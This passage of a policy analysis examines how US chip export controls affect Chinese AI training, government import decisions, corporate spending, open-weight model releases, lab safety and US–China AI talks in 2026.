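The shortage affects training new models much more than running existing ones. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*). *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that open-source software also lets other companies run DeepSeek's larger V4-Pro model on several kinds of Ascend machine. Neither report shows that DeepSeek could train a frontier model on Huawei chips alone.

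Tencent, the owner of WeChat, gave the clearest account of the harm two days after the Commerce Department filed the remote-access rule. Its president, Martin Lau, said both renting and building computing power were now constrained, training would inevitably suffer, and the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model might take longer (TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026)). Lau expected Chinese chips to take over more of the work of running models. Tencent's cloud revenue was unaffected for now (卫夕指北's *小微日活3000万* (2026)), but the company had left some prepaid contracts for computing power.

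Prices also point to a shortage. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). American controls are only part of the cause, because Washington had been willing to license H200s for most of that year and Beijing kept most of them out.

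### What officials and executives say

Official statements are almost uniformly confident. On 12 November 2026 the Foreign Ministry said that China's progress "relies on independent innovation and open cooperation", and the state-backed Global Times headlined its article on American restrictions "doomed to fail" (*How the US uses chip curbs, investment screening, entity listings*, by Hu and Liu, 2026). The Commerce Ministry said the remote-access rule interfered in normal trade and disrupted global supply chains.

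Such confidence is weak evidence of what the government believes, because Beijing has reasons to call the controls futile whether or not it thinks so. It has the follower's usual reason to bluff about self-reliance. Its officials also benefit from sounding confident to their own public, to investors in Chinese chipmakers and to foreign governments deciding whose technology to buy.

Some Chinese sources have acknowledged limits they had reason to play down, which makes their statements more informative. The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang said in the state-run Global Times that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time" (Tao). He blamed the cost of large training clusters and named the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck. EconoTimes reports that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it could not make enough AI chips for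 the Chinese market, even though this weakens its own case for keeping Nvidia out.

Executives speaking to shareholders are probably more candid than officials, because investors will soon see whether a model is late. But executives also have reasons to exaggerate how much the controls hurt them. Tencent's revenue had just missed forecasts and its operating profit had fallen 6%, so American rules were a convenient explanation for delays. A company that wants permission to import chips also has reason to tell Beijing that it can't manage without them.

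### What the government refuses

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of what Chinese actors believe. The most striking is Beijing's refusal of chips that Washington is willing to let China buy. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November 2026 while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports (AsiaOne). Several large internet companies had been able to import only about 10,000 each.

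Letting in all 600,000 H200s would have increased China's AI computing power by roughly a fifth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that China had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, counting those it rents abroad. An H200 has about the same raw speed as an H100, but more memory.

Beijing made an exception in July, when it decided to let selected companies buy limited numbers of the chips if they could explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't do. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought the aim was to relieve a temporary shortage for frontier training while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips for running models. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each had an American licence for up to about 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland, as James (2026) reported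 in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

This pattern makes sense if the Chinese government expects the United States to cut off supplies again and expects Chinese companies to be able to replace them. If it trusted the United States to keep selling, it would have no reason to give up good chips. It would have stockpiled every H200 it could get if it expected a cut-off but doubted its own chipmakers.

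The refusal also suggests that Beijing doesn't think the race will end soon. If it believed that whoever reached AGI in the next two years would dominate the world, giving up a fifth more computing power to help Huawei's sales in 2030 would be reckless. Kyle Chan's testimony to a House committee in April 2026 supports this reading. He said that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about AGI, but that policymakers and the industry as a whole focus more on efficient models, wide adoption and putting AI into physical machines.

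There are other explanations. Huawei may have lobbied well. Beijing may fear that American chips will report their location, as a bill before Congress would require. It may also be holding out for better chips or lower tariffs. And Beijing has given up less than it seems, because it can still approve the chips in Hong Kong later and has so far lost only time.

According to EconoTimes, the New York Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security had helped companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips for at least two years. This suggests that the government believes China still needs American chips. One way to reconcile this with the refusals is that smuggled chips are scarce and expensive, so they help the best laboratories without taking many customers from Huawei.

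### What the companies buy

Chinese AI companies behave as if they badly need American chips now. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the controls allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion, according to the Reuters report. Companies have also signed rental contracts in Southeast Asia worth billions of dollars. When enforcement began to tighten in November, traders reportedly hurried to stockpile restricted chips, as if they expected to lose access to them.

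Chinese companies have not given up either. Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* reports that Tencent expects to keep its spending on AI infrastructure near its peak for another year. If fear of denial were discouraging Chinese companies from competing, cuts to this kind of spending should be among the first signs.

China's government and its AI companies may agree that China is vulnerable to chip controls when training models today and much less so when running them, and differ only in how much they care about the next two years. A company that falls behind this year may lose its customers, while the government can wait for a Chinese supplier and doesn't much mind which company benefits.

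Perceived deniability for China is therefore probably high for frontier training in the near term and lower for everyday use of AI, and the government believes it is falling. That belief matters most for how China behaves. Japan attacked in 1941 expecting to be weaker in two years, but a government that expects to be less vulnerable in five years has a reason to be patient.

This optimism may be misplaced, because Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's output could shrink relative to Nvidia's. New American laws could also widen the gap. McGuire expects that by the end of 2026 Congress will pass the MATCH Act, which would ban exports to China of the most sophisticated chipmaking machines it can still buy from ASML. If Beijing concluded that its chipmakers would never catch up, it might start to believe that its position was getting worse, whereas it now believes it is improving. Strict controls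 would then have reduced China's capabilities but made it more likely to act rashly.

### Patents and self-reliance

*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) tries to measure whether China is becoming more self-reliant by linking 6.4 million Chinese patents to 38 million scientific papers that share technical phrases with them. In 2000, Chinese papers accounted for 1% of these links and American papers for 32%. By 2025, the Chinese share was 26% and the American share 17%.

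The change is larger for recent ideas. Among phrases that were less than ten years old when a patent used them, the share that first appeared in Chinese papers rose from 7% to 46%. Chinese patents in AI and semiconductors now draw more on Chinese papers than on American ones, though American papers were still slightly ahead in high-performance computing.

The trend Chen and Esposito describe can't show that chip controls caused China's rise, and they don't claim it does. The rise began two decades before the controls, and China overtook the United States in 2021, a year before the first broad rule. They also have no comparison group, such as technologies that the United States left alone, to show what would have happened without restrictions.

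The study concludes that withholding American scientific knowledge, which is easy to copy, is losing its effect. This doesn't show that withholding chips is also losing its effect, because a Chinese engineer can know everything in the literature about advanced chips and still have no machine that can make them.

### The turn to open models

Another possible response to denial is to rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run on their own machines. Chinese companies now release many of the best ones. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) tested whether American policy influenced these releases.

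One study used records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to count "forks", the copies of projects that programmers make in their own accounts. It compared the five weeks before and after four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, and the new export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. After these events, weekly forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project in the group it associates with China and by 0.012 in the American group. The difference is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks.

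The design is better than a simple trend, because it compares China with the United States and language-model projects with other software. But it has weaknesses that matter here:

- The researchers guessed where programmers were from the time of day. They assigned everything up to the hour of 17:00 to China and everything later to the United States. GitHub's records normally use Universal Time, in which case the "Chinese" group also includes the European working day and the American morning.
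- Other news could explain the jump. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after that month's controls, and it would have attracted Chinese programmers anyway.
- One of the four events, the CHIPS Act, was mainly a package of subsidies for American chipmaking and did not cut off China's chips.

Jin and colleagues say only that containment is "associated with" the turn to openness, and they note that Chinese policy was promoting open source before the controls. They also find that China published more research on efficient AI after 2022, but the controls may not explain this either. The finding compares numbers of papers, not shares, and the number would have risen if Chinese AI research had simply grown faster overall.

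A more convincing study would compare Chinese developers that lost access to chips with similar ones that kept it, and see whether the first group became more likely to release open models or to buy from Huawei. Until someone does this, the best evidence that controls have changed Chinese behaviour is more direct, such as Lau's account of Tencent's delays and the jump in chip prices. This evidence shows that the controls have slowed some training, but not how much of China's drive for self-reliance would have happened anyway.

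### Safety at Chinese laboratories

None of this work measures whether chip controls have made Chinese laboratories more or less careful. This gap is serious because the first two views disagree mainly about cuts to safety work. To fill it, researchers would need to know how long laboratories tested comparable models before release, how much computing power they gave to safety work, and how both changed when chips became scarcer.

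The indirect evidence is thin and mixed. Tencent expects its next model to be late, which doesn't suggest rushing, but a late model may still have had less testing if chips were short. If the controls did encourage open models, they may also have affected safety, because users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and the developer can't recall it after a dangerous ability is discovered.

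Chip shortages also give Chinese companies a stronger reason to train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. In September 2026, American security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of doing this on an industrial scale, according to Hu and Liu, who dispute the charge. A distilled model gains abilities from the original but may not have been tested as carefully.

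### Talks between Trump and Xi

China has been willing to talk about AI with the controls in force. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China, in its account, called for AI to stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

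Treasury Secretary Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement from the talks included this.

BIS released the remote-access rule, one of the toughest controls in four years, only days before Trump left for Shenzhen. China condemned it as economic coercion and warned of countermeasures, but still went ahead with the meeting. The rule did not produce a binding limit on AI, and the public accounts mention no commitment by either country to inspections or a slower pace.

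The timing doesn't support the claim that the controls led China to join the dialogue. China had already agreed to it in September, before the new rule and while Washington was still licensing H200s. Someone who thinks agreement is possible only when the trailing side can't be stopped could just as easily credit China's growing confidence in its own chips. Both governments also had reasons to meet that were unrelated to chips, including tariffs and fear of AI accidents.

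The United States has mostly used chips to bargain over issues other than AI, such as rare earths, and its H200 decision followed trade negotiations. There is no public sign that it has offered chips in exchange for limits on AI, so whether a follower under an embargo would accept such limits is largely untested.

McGuire expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of 2026. The act would restrict sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. This would make the US threat to deny China chips more credible, because a president could not relax the restrictions in return for a trade deal. But it would also prevent a president from offering the chips in return for an agreement on AI.
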